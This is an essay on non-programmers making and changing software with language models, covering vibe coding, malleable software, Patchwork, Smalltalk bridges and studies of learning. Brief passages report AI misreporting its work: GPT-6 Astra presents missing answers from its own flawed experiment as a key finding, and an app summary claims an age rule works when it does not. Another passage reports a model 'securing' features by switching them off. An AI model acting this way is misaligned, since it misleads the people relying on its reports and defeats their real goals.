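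The same arithmetic works against people with unusual needs. A feature that takes 100 hours to build and helps 20 people requires five hours of work for each person, so a sensible company turns it down. Those 20 people gain the most from being able to change the program, or from finding somebody nearby who can. Litt and colleagues retell a story by the doctor and writer Atul Gawande about a neurosurgeon who worked with a technician to adapt a medical records system to one department. The new screens were faster, and the doctors felt more in control of their work.

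Security is the best argument for Apple's rule. Apple checks each app before releasing it, but that check does little to protect users if the developer can send different code the next day. Some developers do try this. In October 2026 Apple added a rule, 2.5.19, against apps that behave one way during review and another way afterward, such as apps that hide a tool for making fake nude pictures of real people until Apple has approved them. *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (Rijo, 2026) also reports that Apple closed 193,000 developer accounts in the previous year.

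None of this requires software to be as closed as it is. To protect reliability and limit support work, a company could refuse to help with altered copies and give owners an easy way to restore the original. Security is harder because users often choose to run code from strangers, as with most Scratch projects, and criminals can persuade people to install harmful code. That risk is a reason to limit what such code can access. Apple already lets people build and share programs in Shortcuts, so it evidently thinks such limits can work.

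Business choices explain some of the restrictions that safety does not. For example, charging for HyperCard's authoring tools did not make users safer. It is less clear whether Apple objected to vibe coding apps for business reasons. Apple had accepted some of these apps for months before objecting, and it left a similar one, v0, alone, which is consistent with protecting its revenue. But uneven enforcement would also be expected if, as AppleInsider describes, Apple's review system was designed for apps that stay the same after approval and is poorly suited to apps that change.

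Few users of open-source software change it, even though its makers publish the source code and allow anyone to do so. This suggests that business secrecy isn't the main obstacle. Litt and colleagues observe that even changing the color of a button can mean setting up a programmer's tools and finding one's way around a large body of code, which puts off skilled programmers too. Users have permission to make the change but still face MacLean's cliff. Designing a slope takes extra work, and most software developers have never done it, whether or not they publish their code.

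## What can people who do not program now make with a language model?

People who have never programmed can now use a language model to make a working game, a personal tool or a small database in minutes or hours, without reading any code. Checking whether the program does what they wanted and fixing the last mistakes take longer. Many of the most impressive examples come from skilled programmers, so they are better evidence of what the models can do than of what a beginner can do with them.

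### From a request to a running program

A language model writes code the same way it writes prose. It takes the text so far, which may include the user's request, earlier messages and existing code, and calculates how likely each possible next token is. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or a bracket. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the program is complete. Because the model was trained on a vast amount of code, the likely continuation of a request for a space game is usually code that works. But the choice of token involves chance, and *Will Code Remain a Relevant User Interface for End-User Programming* (Sarkar, 2023) notes that the same request can produce widely different results.

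Writing code doesn't run it, so most programs come out of a loop:

1. The user describes the program, for example a game in which two players steer spaceships and shoot at each other.
2. The model writes the code, perhaps a few hundred lines of JavaScript, a language that any web browser can run.
3. The browser runs the code.
4. The run reveals a problem. There may be an error message, a screenshot with one ship missing, or a complaint from the user that the left player can't turn.
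5. The model receives this along with the earlier conversation and the code, and writes a corrected version.

The tools differ mainly in how much of this loop they leave to the user. Code completion, which GitHub Copilot brought to many programmers in 2021, suggests the next few lines of code in an editor. The user still has to assemble the program, run it and find the errors, so completion is of little use to someone who can't code. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, could write a whole program from a description, but at first people had to copy it somewhere else to run it. Later chat tools, such as Claude with its Artifacts feature, show the running program beside the conversation, so the user can try it and type what is wrong with it.

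Coding agents repeat the loop on their own. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) dates the spread of these agents to early 2025. An agent may repeat the loop many times before the user looks at the result. This works well for a misspelled name, because the computer reports the error, but less well when the ships turn too slowly for the user's taste, because the computer has no error to report.

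The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) quotes his description of programmers who "forget that the code even exists".

### Asking for a sun

Suppose Beth, the nine-year-old in Kay's 1972 story, has a Spacewar game that a chat tool made for her, and she types "Add a sun that pulls the ships toward it". Programs that simulate gravity are common, so the model would probably write something like this:

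```
dx = sun.x - ship.x
dy = sun.y - ship.y
r = Math.sqrt(dx*dx + dy*dy)
ship.vx = ship.vx + 10000 * dx / r**3
ship.vy = ship.vy + 10000 * dy / r**3
```

The first two lines calculate how far the sun is from the ship horizontally and vertically, and the third gives the straight-line distance, *r*. Dividing `dx` and `dy` by *r* gives the direction of the pull, and dividing by *r*² makes it weaken with the square of the distance. If the ship is 30 units to the right of the sun and 40 above it, *r* is 50, and the ship's horizontal and vertical speeds change by −2.4 and −3.2, a combined pull of 4. At twice the distance, they change by −0.6 and −0.8, a pull of 1. This is the real law of gravity, which Beth never reached in the story.

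The new Beth has to say only that there is a sun and that it pulls. The code also needs several details that her sentence leaves out.

| Question | A likely answer in the code | What a player would see |
|---|---|---|
| How does the pull change with distance? | Inverse square | Ships race past the sun and slow down far away |
| What happens very close to the sun? | A limit on the pull, or an explosion | Ships survive a near miss, or don't |
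| Does the sun pull torpedoes too? | Yes or no | Shots curve or fly straight |
| How do the ships start? | At the speed for a circular orbit | Nobody falls in at once |
| How strong is the pull? | Whatever suits the size of the screen | Escaping is easy or hard |

Some of these choices affect the physics. Near the sun, *r* approaches zero and the pull becomes enormous, so programmers often add a constant to *r*². If the constant is 400, the pull at 14 units falls from about 51 to about 10. The ship's elliptical orbit then turns on every lap, which a planet's would not do under Newton's gravity from a single sun alone. A child watching the game might think planets move like this.

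In Smalltalk, Beth's edit took effect within a second or two while the ships kept flying. A chat tool takes from a few seconds to several minutes to write a new version, and the game usually restarts. But Beth spent most of her time on the problem rather than the edit, and she needed help from Jimmy, her teacher and the library. She had to notice that the direction of the pull depends on where the ship is. A Beth with a chat tool types one sentence and only has to notice that her ship is going around the sun.

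The new Beth can still experiment. She can open the code and change 10,000 to 20,000, ask for a slider that changes the number while the ships are moving, or ask for an explanation of the rule in plain words. She can also ask for two suns side by side, one with the inverse-square law and one with a pull that grows with distance, and time the laps. But to ask for that, she has to suspect that gravity could follow another rule. Sarkar calls this "awareness of the possible". Even someone with a powerful model is at a disadvantage if it never occurs to them that the computer could do a certain thing. Beth also has less reason to wonder about the rule if the game works on the first try than if her ship flies off the wrong way.

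### What the models can do in late 2026

Current models can easily make a game like Spacewar. Willison (2026), a programmer who has written about vibe coding since its early days, thinks October 2026 was a turning point for making games this way. Using the ordinary chat app on his phone, he asked Claude Opus 5.5 for a fun and beautiful game about appreciating the differences between two computer-generated trees. After 3 hours and 7 minutes, it returned a spot-the-difference game with music, animation and achievements, which he found compelling. He improved another game, about drone strategy, partly by typing "Make it a LOT more fun".

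Models do worse at changing large professional programs. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, tests this skill with *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks, based on projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each. They also set the criteria for accepting or rejecting a solution. A solution scores zero if it has any fault that would lead a maintainer to reject it (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). The best model in October, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5 percent. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

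Cognition thinks models have become very good at following long, careful specifications but still struggle to infer what users want and to respect unstated constraints. Its example of a careful specification, taken from another test, requires a program at least 5,000 times faster than an existing one, lists the features to leave out, and specifies how to handle `1 == True`. Someone who can't program wouldn't write a request like that, so beginners depend more than professionals on the model to infer what they want but haven't said.

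Epoch AI, a research group, has tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The first round covered six models and 11 tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. They did better on clearly defined work, including coding, than on work that needed judgment. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

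In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models fell short of the employee standard.

Software for personal use doesn't have to meet these standards. Nobody has to accept Beth's game into a larger project, and she can tell by playing whether she likes it. But one failure from Epoch's October round could easily happen to an amateur. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and limited the length of their output so severely that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models. The program ran without crashing, so only someone who understood the experiment would have spotted the mistake.

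### A school-trips app in seven minutes

*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) gives one of the most detailed accounts of an app made by a non-programmer. Cristina Mancas teaches children aged 6 to 11 in Bucharest and had no background in software development. She wanted a program to manage school trips, including who had signed up and who had paid. She wrote most of a detailed description in Romanian and gave it to Google AI Studio, which built the app in about seven minutes.

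The result looked impressive. It had nine linked tables, menus in excellent Romanian, and sample data with real Romanian towns and plausible pupils' names. It blocked attempts to store the same pupil twice. When she added pupils to a class, it offered only those who were old enough and not already in another class that year. Testing took more than 24 hours of work and turned up many faults.

| What the teacher wanted | What the app did |
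|---|---|
| Only pupils born after 2013 and at least six years old | Applied the rule in the pop-up calendar, but accepted any date typed by hand |
| A list of pupils who had not paid on time | Listed everyone on the trip |
| Totals for each trip | Printed the column headings one place too far left |
| Sensible trip dates, which she had not specified | Accepted a trip in the year 1 |
| A Microsoft Access database | Ran only as a web app that she could not download |

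The summary that came with the app listed the age rule among its finished features, so reading the summary was no substitute for testing.

Mancas and Mancas conclude that such tools can, in the end, give non-programmers the apps they need without expert help. Their own case doesn't quite show this, because Cristina Mancas had help from Christian Mancas, a computer scientist who has written about database design. He added four technical requirements to the description and tested the database himself. She was also an experienced user of Access databases and had recently made more than 20 things with Google's AI tools on a course. When they published, the two were still collecting bugs to send back to Google AI Studio, so it is unknown whether she could have got them fixed.

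Christian Mancas built a similar database by hand in about four hours. The model generated its version in seven minutes, which saved most of that time, but testing took at least 200 times as long as generation. Most teachers would test much less than two people writing a paper, and would probably discover the faults later, while using the database with real pupils and real money.

### Who checks the program?

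Larger studies suggest that non-programmers in general find checking difficult. Fawzy and colleagues surveyed 162 people who vibe code, split equally among non-developers, novices and professionals. Of the non-developers, 59 percent had vibe coded creative or hobby projects, 52 percent small scripts and 31 percent web or mobile apps. Only 17 percent had made something for production use at work, compared with 33 percent of professionals.

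The three groups had similar opinions of the code's quality but treated the code differently. About 45 percent of the professionals said they always checked it before using it, and only non-developers said they never did. The less experienced groups found the code harder to understand and relied more on asking the model again when something went wrong. These results are self-reported, and the groups are not clearly separated. Of 96 people who answered the question about their experience twice, about four weeks apart, 25 chose a different group the second time.

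Asking the model again can fail badly. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* mentions a non-professional who pasted 31 error messages in a row into the tool. Each message described only the latest failure, and someone who can't read the code can't tell whether the repairs are getting closer to a solution. Coding agents now handle many such errors without involving the user. They are less help with faults that produce no message, like the school app's list of debtors.

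It is hard to say how often non-programmers succeed. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) analyzed 132 descriptions of people's experiences with vibe coding from blogs, forums and similar sources. About 64 percent described quick success, 13 percent described struggling to find the right request, and 11 percent described a breakdown or an abandoned project. But people who quickly got an app working are more likely to write about it than people who gave up, and the sample includes both professionals and beginners. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a later review, found that 78 percent of its sources discussed novices or non-programmers, but there was too little evidence to determine which tasks suit vibe coding best.

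Some people who can make their own software would rather not. In April 2026 the journalist Matthew Yglesias wrote that, after five months, he didn't "want to vibecode" and preferred to pay software companies that use AI to make better and cheaper products.

It is hard to find good figures on how many apps made by non-programmers are insecure. Fawzy and colleagues cite research in which AI-generated code had security weaknesses and users thought it was more secure than it was. They know of no study that measured how this overconfidence varies with experience. A security hole is easy to miss because the program works normally for everyone who uses it as intended. For example, the tests of the school-trips app covered its tables, queries and behavior, but not whether a stranger could read the children's names and birth dates. A teacher would have to think to check this before entering real pupils'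 data.

Keeping a program working is also harder than starting one. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and Hugging Face's *VibeGame* reports that performance gets worse as that space fills up, which happens quickly with a game. A fix for the torpedoes may then break the scoring. Professionals have a related problem. Fawzy and colleagues describe a study in which open-source projects that adopted a coding agent moved faster at first, but their code became more complicated and stayed that way. The added complexity was associated with slower progress later. Nobody knows whether this problem is worse for amateurs, whose programs are smaller but who are less likely to notice the added complexity.

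### Small tools by skilled programmers

Simon Willison and Christopher Meiklejohn, two skilled programmers, have shown how useful small personal programs can be. Willison had 244 vibe-coded tools on his website by November 2026. One makes QR codes that connect a phone to a Wi-Fi network. Another looks for signs that an account on the social network Bluesky is a reply bot, such as answering within seconds. Few companies would develop such narrow tools, but Willison could often get one with a short request.

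Willison's requests depend on what he knows, though. When he wanted a better way to edit one project's news page, he told Claude to copy the project's code, look at a particular file and how the site displayed it, and build a preview that highlighted two kinds of formatting error. A non-programmer with the same problem might not know that the file existed. Willison also knows when to be suspicious. After Claude Opus 5.5 greatly extended one of his more ambitious experiments, he wrote that he "wouldn't trust this thing at all".

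In *Software for One*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes an iPhone app he built with AI because he has celiac disease and often travels to concerts. It finds nearby restaurants with gluten-free reviews and matches each one to the same branch on a delivery service, so he can eat at his hotel. He had a usable version in five hours. A second app, which tells him what is playing on a film channel, also took about five hours.

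Early versions of the restaurant app sometimes found nothing, or missed chains he knew were safe for him. He and the AI changed how it searched, and tested it at a fixed location in Denver before using his real position again. Anyone with his illness could have noticed the missing restaurants, but holding the location constant to find a fault is a programmer's technique. He also had his own servers to build on. He wants such apps to be practical for people who have never programmed, but says his experience doesn't show that they are.

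Meiklejohn is unsure how much work his apps will take to maintain over five years. He has seen agents produce software that was much easier to add to than to keep working. But a tool for organizing one trip only has to last a weekend. Much of what non-programmers want may be like this, so maintenance may be less of a problem for them than for a company. Keeping an app on an iPhone for longer is harder, because permission to run a personal app under Apple's free arrangement expires after seven days.

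His parents, who didn't work in computing, wrote small programs on a Commodore to automate parts of their jobs, but they had to learn BASIC first.

### Can plain language replace code?

If a model can turn a goal into a program, people who want software for themselves may no longer need to work with code. Sarkar, who studies end-user programming at Microsoft, took this possibility seriously in 2023, noting that such users often find code an obstacle and care more about the task than the program. Many are content with a program that handles most cases, and correct the rest by hand. As models get better at working out the context of a request, informal requests should succeed more often.

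Sarkar also gave reasons to keep code. It lets people control how a program works as well as what it produces, for instance to stop it from looking up private data. It can make small mistakes, such as counting one item too many, easier to find. It also gives people something to trust, since a spreadsheet user who sees SUM in a formula can rely on the addition, whereas a model's explanation of its own code may be wrong.

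The teacher's list of debtors shows what code can and can't make exact. She asked for the pupils who had not paid at least one day before the trip. Suppose the trip is on October 15. Ana paid on October 10, Dan paid on October 15, and Mia hasn't paid. Two possible conditions give different lists:

| Condition in the code | Who is on the list |
|---|---|
| No payment date | Mia |
| No payment date, or a date after October 14 | Dan and Mia |

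Taken literally, the request includes Dan, who paid late but owes nothing. A teacher who only wants to collect money doesn't need his name. A condition that includes Dan and one that leaves him out are both exact instructions to the computer, but which is right depends on what the teacher wants the list for. A programmer who hadn't thought of Dan could easily write the wrong one. The teacher can also make the choice in plain language, by writing "list only pupils who still owe money", but she has to know that there is a choice to make.

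A model can also follow the wording of a request without doing what the person wanted. Willison quotes a developer whose team asked GPT-6 Astra to apply the fixes from a security review. The model "made the insecure things secure by turning them off". No one had told it to keep the features working, because a human colleague would have assumed that.

People can prevent such results by writing more precisely, but their requests then start to look like code. Christian Mancas added the line "All foreign keys must have referential integrity enforced" to the school description, and hardly any teacher could have written it, even though it is an ordinary sentence. Sarkar calls this the "illusion of informality", meaning that asking a model for software may still be programming at a higher level. He notes that frustration with the vagueness of ordinary language helped produce formal logic and, eventually,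 programming languages. He thinks the language for instructing models may develop as legal and scientific language did, with people becoming formal where they need to be. A child could then write most of a request loosely but be precise where it matters, for example by writing "the pull falls with the square of the distance".

A description can't fully replace the code a model writes from it. If Beth saves her request but throws away the game, she loses the only exact record of its rules, and the same request may give her a different game next month, with torpedoes that curve.

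It is harder to say how that record helps someone who can't read it. Sarkar doubts that such people could fall back on code when a model fails. As models improve, the remaining failures will be in difficult programs, and these users already struggle with easy ones. They could instead check a program with examples in their own terms. Beth can ask for the pull at 100 and 200 units and see whether the second is a quarter of the first. The teacher can enter Ana, Dan and Mia and see who appears on the list. Neither needs to know code for this, but examples test only the cases someone thinks of, and few teachers would think to enter a trip in the year 1.

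## Can an AI assistant change the programs people already use?

An AI assistant can change many of the programs people already use, but how much depends on what it can access. It can change almost anything if it has the source code. If it has only the screen to work from, it can add buttons and shortcuts but can't alter the program's own calculations. Most AI tools make a new, separate program instead of changing an existing one, whereas Kay wanted owners to be able to open any part of the system they were already using.

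### A chef in a food court

In *Malleable Software*, Litt and colleagues argued that AI code generation would leave big problems unsolved even if every computer user could write perfect code. They compared an AI coding assistant to a talented chef in a food court, who can do little for the customers because they buy finished meals from a menu and the chef has no kitchen.

Suppose Beth plays a Spacewar game that she bought, and she wants to add a sun to it. A chat tool can make her another Spacewar with a sun, but her friends and scores are still in the old one.

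Generated tools can have trouble sharing data. The Bucharest teacher's school-trips app had its own tables of pupils. A school that already kept a register would have to copy the names into the app, then update both whenever a child changed class. Ordinary files avoid some of this, since a person can brighten a photo in one program and write a note on it in another. But the programs have to support the same format, and one may store a pupil's name in a single field while another uses two. Litt and colleagues describe a prototype called Cambria that translated between such formats continuously, so that each tool could keep its own. They had not yet made a version fit for everyday use.

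If Beth wants slightly weaker gravity, changing one number directly is faster than describing the change to a model and waiting for new code. Potluck, another prototype, lets people make small changes directly. A cook writes a recipe as plain text, and small rules find the quantities and scale them. A model can draft the rules, but the cook can see them, edit them and watch the numbers change. Potluck's weakness was that the rules became complicated when they had to connect related pieces of free text.

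### Ways into an existing program

| Route | What it can change | Who has to allow it | When the original changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser extension or script | What reaches the user's own browser | The browser's maker, but not the website | A redesigned page can break it |
| Plugin | Whatever the program's makers have opened to plugins | The program's makers | It keeps working if they keep the same connections |
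| Altered copy of an open-source program | Everything that runs on the user's machine | The license already allows it, but a device's maker may control installation | Someone has to merge the update into the copy |
| Agent working through the screen | Controls, and sequences of clicks and typing | The user and the operating system | A moved button can break it |
| Interface generated on request | How data and actions appear | Whoever holds the data | There is no fixed screen to break, but a new data format can cause errors |

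If Beth's Spacewar runs in a web page and her browser calculates the ships' movements, a script can replace that calculation and add a sun. If the company's server calculates them, the script can only change the picture. Neither change requires the company's permission, just as ad blockers don't require a website's. Litt and colleagues warn that such changes can take tedious detective work, often clash with one another, and are hard to maintain. A coding agent can do much of the detective work and try to repair the script after the page changes.

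Many desktop programs are also built as web pages, so similar changes are possible there. *Injectra* (Sun, 2026) describes a tool that connects to such a program while it is running, or adds a small piece of code that loads when the program starts, and then sends new code into the page. Sun tried this on 38 applications already installed on one Mac, and the new code ran in all of them. In a demonstration built on Injectra, the user selects something on the screen and describes a change, a language model writes the code, and Injectra delivers it. The code has to find the right button or message on the page, so an update that rearranges the page can break it.

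Plugins survive updates better because the program's makers promise to keep the connections they rely on stable. But most applications have no plugin system, since a good one is hard to design. An agent can write a plugin for someone who can't write one, but if Spacewar's makers let plugins change only the ships' colors, no plugin can add a sun. *Automated Functional Testing for Malleable Mobile Application Driven from User Intent* (2026) proposes a compromise: users ask for features in their own words and receive a personal version of the app, while the company keeps control of its code. Users could then get changes that no plugin could make, but only through the company.

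An open-source game gives Beth the most freedom. A coding agent can download the source code, find the part that moves the ships, add her rule and build a new copy. But when the developers release an update, someone has to combine their version with hers. Programmers' tools do this automatically when the two sets of changes are in different places, and report a conflict when they overlap. An agent can try to resolve the conflict, but a merge that reports no conflict can be more dangerous. Beth's rule works because the game measures positions from the center of the screen, where the sun is. If the update measures them from the top left corner instead, the versions merge without a warning, and her rule then pulls every ship toward that corner. Beth would see this at once, but a similar mistake in an accounting program could go unnoticed for months.

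### Changing a program through its screen

In *Interface Quilt*, Qiu, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) changed programs without their source code or their makers' help. First, a coding agent operates the program as a person would, clicking on menus and hovering over icons to learn what they do. It then writes an "interface patch", a small program that draws new controls over the original program's window. When someone uses these controls, the patch clicks and types in the program underneath. The agent has finished its work by then, so the same action always triggers the same steps.

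One patch adds a text-size slider to PowerPoint. It positions the slider by reading the number in PowerPoint's size box, and types a new number into the box when the user drags the slider. Another covers the Send button in Slack, a messaging program, with a lookalike that waits before sending. A third lets someone working on a slide retouch a picture with Affinity, a separate graphics program. The patch transfers the picture back and forth by clicking through both programs' menus, and the user can't use the computer while it does so. This is a clumsy way for tools to share data, but it works with any program that can import and export files.

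Most of the limits arise because a patch can work only with what is visible. Qiu and colleagues could not make one slider that changed the size, weight and color of text together, because the patch would have had to keep clicking through hidden panels. They also say that you can't recreate a program's internal calculations by watching it. A patch could therefore draw a sun in the middle of Beth's Spacewar, but the ships would fly straight through it.

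Patches also work only if the window is the same size as when the agent built them. Each round of building and testing can take tens of minutes, and the agent needs control of the computer during that time. Some patches pose privacy risks. One reads an unsent Slack message from the screen and sends it to an OpenAI model to check its tone, which an employer might not allow. The evidence consists of demonstrations by the system's developers, who don't consider it ready for ordinary users.

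Even so, Litt and colleagues were too pessimistic when they wrote that an AI assistant could do little for users of closed-source applications. The assistant still can't change the applications' source code, but it can now do quite a lot with what the applications deliver to users.

### A computer without applications

People may not need to alter old programs if a model can generate an interface whenever they need one. In *Co-Disclosing the Computer*, Rost (2026) imagines a computer with no fixed applications. In one scenario, a person types "To Stephanie" on a blank screen. The computer turns this into an email, fills in Stephanie's address and offers to insert a shopping list the couple share. In another, someone sketches a garden on a tablet. A slider for the seasons appears beside the drawing, and when the person draws a pond, the computer suggests a water filter.

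Each scenario repeats the same cycle. The person writes or draws something, the model interprets it and writes code, the computer runs the code, and the person reacts to the result. Rost calls this "co-disclosure", meaning that the person and the model settle what the computer is while using it. The paper is a philosophical argument. Rost did not build such a computer or have anyone try one, and says studies of real use are still needed.

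Rost counts the Dynabook among the idea's predecessors, but notes that people in that tradition had to create new behavior deliberately. In the garden scenario, the seasons slider appears without anyone asking for it. That saves effort, but the gardener has not decided how the simulated plants grow and may never check. Rost also warns that training data, safety filters and company decisions limit what the computer offers, and that people may not be able to imagine a possibility it never suggests. To counter this, Rost wants users to be able to see why the computer changed, go back through earlier steps and question its choices.

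The email scenario also works only if the model has permission to read the person's contacts and the shared list, so a company that stores either one can prevent it. A generated interface has no old version to maintain, but people who have learned where everything is may want the layout to stay the same. *Gradual Generation of User Interfaces as a Design Method for Malleable Software* (2026) suggests making generated interfaces customizable by creating them in stages and using the intermediate versions to organize the changes a person can make.

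### Patchwork

Ink & Switch, the independent research lab that published *Malleable Software*, has built Patchwork, a browser-based environment that people can change while they work in it. Patchwork stores documents and the code for its editing tools in the same way, and keeps everyone's copies synchronized. Documents aren't tied to a particular tool, so people can open the same text in two tools at once. They can also send a colleague a tool as a link.

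Litt and colleagues wrote their essay in Patchwork. They realized it was too long, but they couldn't easily see the length of each section. During a writing session, one of them used AI to make a word counter in a few minutes. It worked on the existing essay and updated the totals as people typed. Another author wanted it and got it through a link. With a word counter from an ordinary chat tool, they would probably have had to paste in the essay again after every edit. They also made a tool for assigning feedback requests and hardly used it, but this mattered little because it was quick to make and easy to remove.

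In *chitter chatter*, Patchwork researcher chee rabbits describes a later experiment in which people on a video call talk about a tool they would like while a model builds it from a live transcript. Each person's browser transcribes only that person's voice. Every new line prompts the model, which receives the whole conversation, writes the tool and pins it where everyone can see it. The model can also run the tool and read its error messages. While making one that finds a convenient meeting point in London, it typed into the search box and clicked the buttons to find mistakes. The design keeps people's attention on what the tool should do and well away from its code, and rabbits thinks it "feels inhumane" for anyone to have to read what a model wrote.

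According to Ink & Switch's *A Peek At Patchwork Progress*, the lab's staff have kept most of their documents and prototypes in Patchwork for two years and work in it every day. One of them, the songwriter John Mumm, has combined several of his small music tools there, although he hadn't designed them to work together. This is better evidence than a demonstration, because people don't usually keep their real work in a system that gets in the way. But the staff are researchers and programmers who can repair Patchwork when it breaks. The first public release was in July 2026, so there has been little time to find out how a teacher or a nine-year-old would manage.

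Patchwork also falls short of its goal. Reed complains in *Breadboard* that users see a sidebar, an editor and a toolbar, but not what connects them or how to change the connections. Litt and colleagues were unsure who should decide when several people share a tool and want different things from it. The original maker might stay in charge, everyone might be free to change it, or people might each change a separate copy.

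To test how far sharing can go, Dan Ingalls, who built the early versions of Smalltalk, worked with Warth and van Hardenberg to put an entire live system, including its classes, methods and objects, into one document that several people could change at the same time. They report mixed results in *The Livelymerge Experiment*. Changes that are harmless separately can cause damage together. For example, if a game needs at least one sun and has two, Beth and Jimmy could each delete a different one at the same time, leaving the merged game with none. The experiment didn't involve AI, but two people's AI agents could cause the same problem, probably faster.

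### Language models in Smalltalk

Smalltalk seems well suited to a coding agent because the agent could replace one method in a running game and inspect the ships immediately. But most agents work with text files, and Smalltalk normally keeps its code in an image with the objects that use it. In *LLM agents in Smalltalk*, Olszewski (2026) told other Smalltalk programmers that this made their environments "quite walled gardens".

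Programmers have connected AI models to existing programs in two ways. One is to connect the model to the live system, as John McIntosh did, whose Scratch player Apple removed from its store in 2010. In January, McIntosh announced a link to Cuis, a version of Smalltalk, in *Claude & Smalltalk* (2026). McIntosh's *ClaudeSmalltalk* (2026) also works with Squeak and gives a model 14 tools, which let it browse classes, run code, rewrite methods and save the image. With these tools, a model could read Beth's "step" method, add gravity and check where her ship goes without restarting the game. *LLM-Pharo-MCP* similarly connects a model to Pharo, another version of Smalltalk.

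*Introducing smalltalk-dev-plugin* describes the other kind of bridge, in which the model edits ordinary text files, then imports them into Pharo and tests them there. This suits existing agents better but loses part of what makes Smalltalk unusual, because the main copy of the program is now in the files and the live system is used to test it.

Files also leave out the current state of the objects, so a model that adds speed slots to the class Ship may not account for ships already in flight, whose new slots are empty. Evref-BL, which publishes another tool for connecting agents to Pharo, tells developers to check live behavior in the image because reading the source is not enough.

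These tools are for people who already program in Smalltalk. It is hard to find any test of whether they help beginners, or whether models make better changes in a live system than in ordinary files.

### Is readable source code enough?

Capable agents may make environments like Patchwork and Smalltalk unnecessary. Litt and colleagues thought that having to set up a programmer's tools and navigate a large codebase kept people from changing open-source software, but an agent can do both. If it can rewrite any program whose source it can read, people could keep their ordinary software and ask for changes when they need them.

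The experience of people who build special environments partly supports this. *Malleable Software* describes writing the code for a word counter in an ordinary desktop editor, then moving it into Patchwork. Rabbits thinks models work well when they can run code and see the results, and notes that the ordinary command line already lets them do this. Models are also very good at JavaScript, the language of the web, while Smalltalk programmers have had to build software bridges before an agent could work in their systems.

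But much of the software people use doesn't come with readable source code, and some of it runs on companies' servers. Even with the source, agents still make mistakes, as Cognition found when it tested whether maintainers would accept agents' changes. Beth doesn't need a maintainer's approval to change her own copy, but she has to live with any faults and either merge every later update herself or pay for an agent to do it.

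Separate programs also become harder to connect as their number grows. Five programs form 10 pairs and twenty form 190, so an agent that wrote a separate link for each pair would soon have many links to maintain. With a shared store of data, each program needs only one connection. An agent could build such a store, but the result would be something like Patchwork.

Making code easier to produce doesn't guarantee that people will want to change their programs. *Social.Wiki* (2026), which describes a system of websites that their users can rewrite, discusses whether people have "the skills, time, or courage" to change software, and adds that AI is rapidly changing this. An agent supplies skill and saves time, but courage depends more on whether people can undo a change and whether it could hurt anyone else. Social.Wiki therefore keeps a site's code separate from its users' data, so that a community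 can control changes to the code without holding up everyday messages, and a malicious site can't delete people's important data.

Researchers may also not have to choose between existing environments and new ones. Ink & Switch's *Dispatch* (2025) describes a paper in which Orion Reed and Christopher Shank urge live programming researchers to improve existing environments as well as build new ones, even where the existing ones resist modification. An agent could do some of this work by adding a gravity slider to an ordinary game, so that Beth could adjust gravity without asking the agent again. She would still need the agent to change anything else, whereas in Smalltalk she could open the method for a rule and change it herself.

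## Do people understand the programs that AI writes for them?

People often don't understand the programs that AI writes for them. In short experiments, people who let a language model do all the work have tended to do worse afterward on tests taken without it. People who ask for explanations, or change the code by hand, can learn about as much as people who work alone. This matters for the Dynabook because Kay cared more about what people learned from making a program than about the program itself. But most of the experiments lasted hours or weeks, and few followed children building their own programs.

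A person can understand a program without reading its code, as long as she can state its rules, predict their effects and correct them.

### Learning a library with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, ready-made Python code that helps a program do several things at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, but none had used Trio. Shen and Tamkin randomly gave half of them a chat assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write complete solutions. The other half had the instructions and could search the web.

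Everyone had 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other parts of the program run, and the second was to fetch records and handle missing ones. Then they took a 27-point quiz without AI. It tested concepts, reading code and finding errors, but not writing code, since people can easily fix syntax errors by searching or asking an AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average. Shen and Tamkin describe this as a 17 percent difference, though it is about 15 percent of the available points. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The AI group was not significantly faster, although all 26 of its members finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

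The programmers without AI had also run into more errors, a median of three against one. A common Trio mistake shows what the others missed:

```
trio.sleep(1)
await trio.sleep(1)
```

The first line prepares a one-second wait but never starts it, so Python prints a warning. The second line makes the program wait. To get rid of the warning, a programmer has to learn that preparing a job and running it are separate steps, which the quiz tested. A programmer who pastes in correct code never sees the warning.

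Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
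| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

Together these 24 people averaged about 51 percent, so the programmers without AI must have averaged roughly 67 percent. The people who asked about concepts, or asked for explanations with their code, therefore did about as well as those without an assistant. Only the two people in the top row did clearly better, which is too few to prove much. The programmers also chose their own way of working, so those who asked good questions may already have been better learners.

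The last group was the slowest and learned the least. Its members resemble the amateur who pasted 31 error messages in a row into a coding tool. People who retyped the AI's code by hand scored no better than people who pasted it.

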